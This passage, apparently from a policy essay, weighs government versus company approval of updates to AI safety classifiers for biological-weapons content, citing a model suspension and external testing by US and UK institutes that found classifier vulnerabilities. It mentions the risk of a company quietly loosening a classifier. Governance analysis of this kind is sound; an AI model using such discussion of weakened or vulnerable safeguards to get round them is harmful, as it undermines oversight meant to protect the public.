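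Only a government body can forbid a release. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for seriously considering government approval of frontier AI, citing the FDA's experience with AI devices, but it also makes seven recommendations that it considers necessary for approval to be possible. According to Duball, the United States is keeping to self-regulation for now. The June suspension of Fable 5 is also a poor model for routine approval. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern, which left the company to infer what it had to fix. Anthropic has since called for strong regulation, with a "durable, transparent process" for government involvement in releases.

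People who favour government approval and people who favour internal approval disagree mostly about which danger is greater. The company should decide if the main danger is that a new attack will spread while officials deliberate, but someone outside must be able to refuse an update if the main danger is that the company will quietly weaken a classifier to please customers. This second danger depends on the type of update, since it is almost absent with a stricter threshold and large with a more permissive biology policy.

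The scheme therefore leaves individual updates to the company and has outsiders help check the plan and the results. Governments can already test classifiers without approving them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that both bodies tested several versions of the company's classifiers and found vulnerabilities before and after deployment. Developers should extend that access to every policy change or loosened threshold on a biological weapons classifier, and give the testers both the old and new versions.
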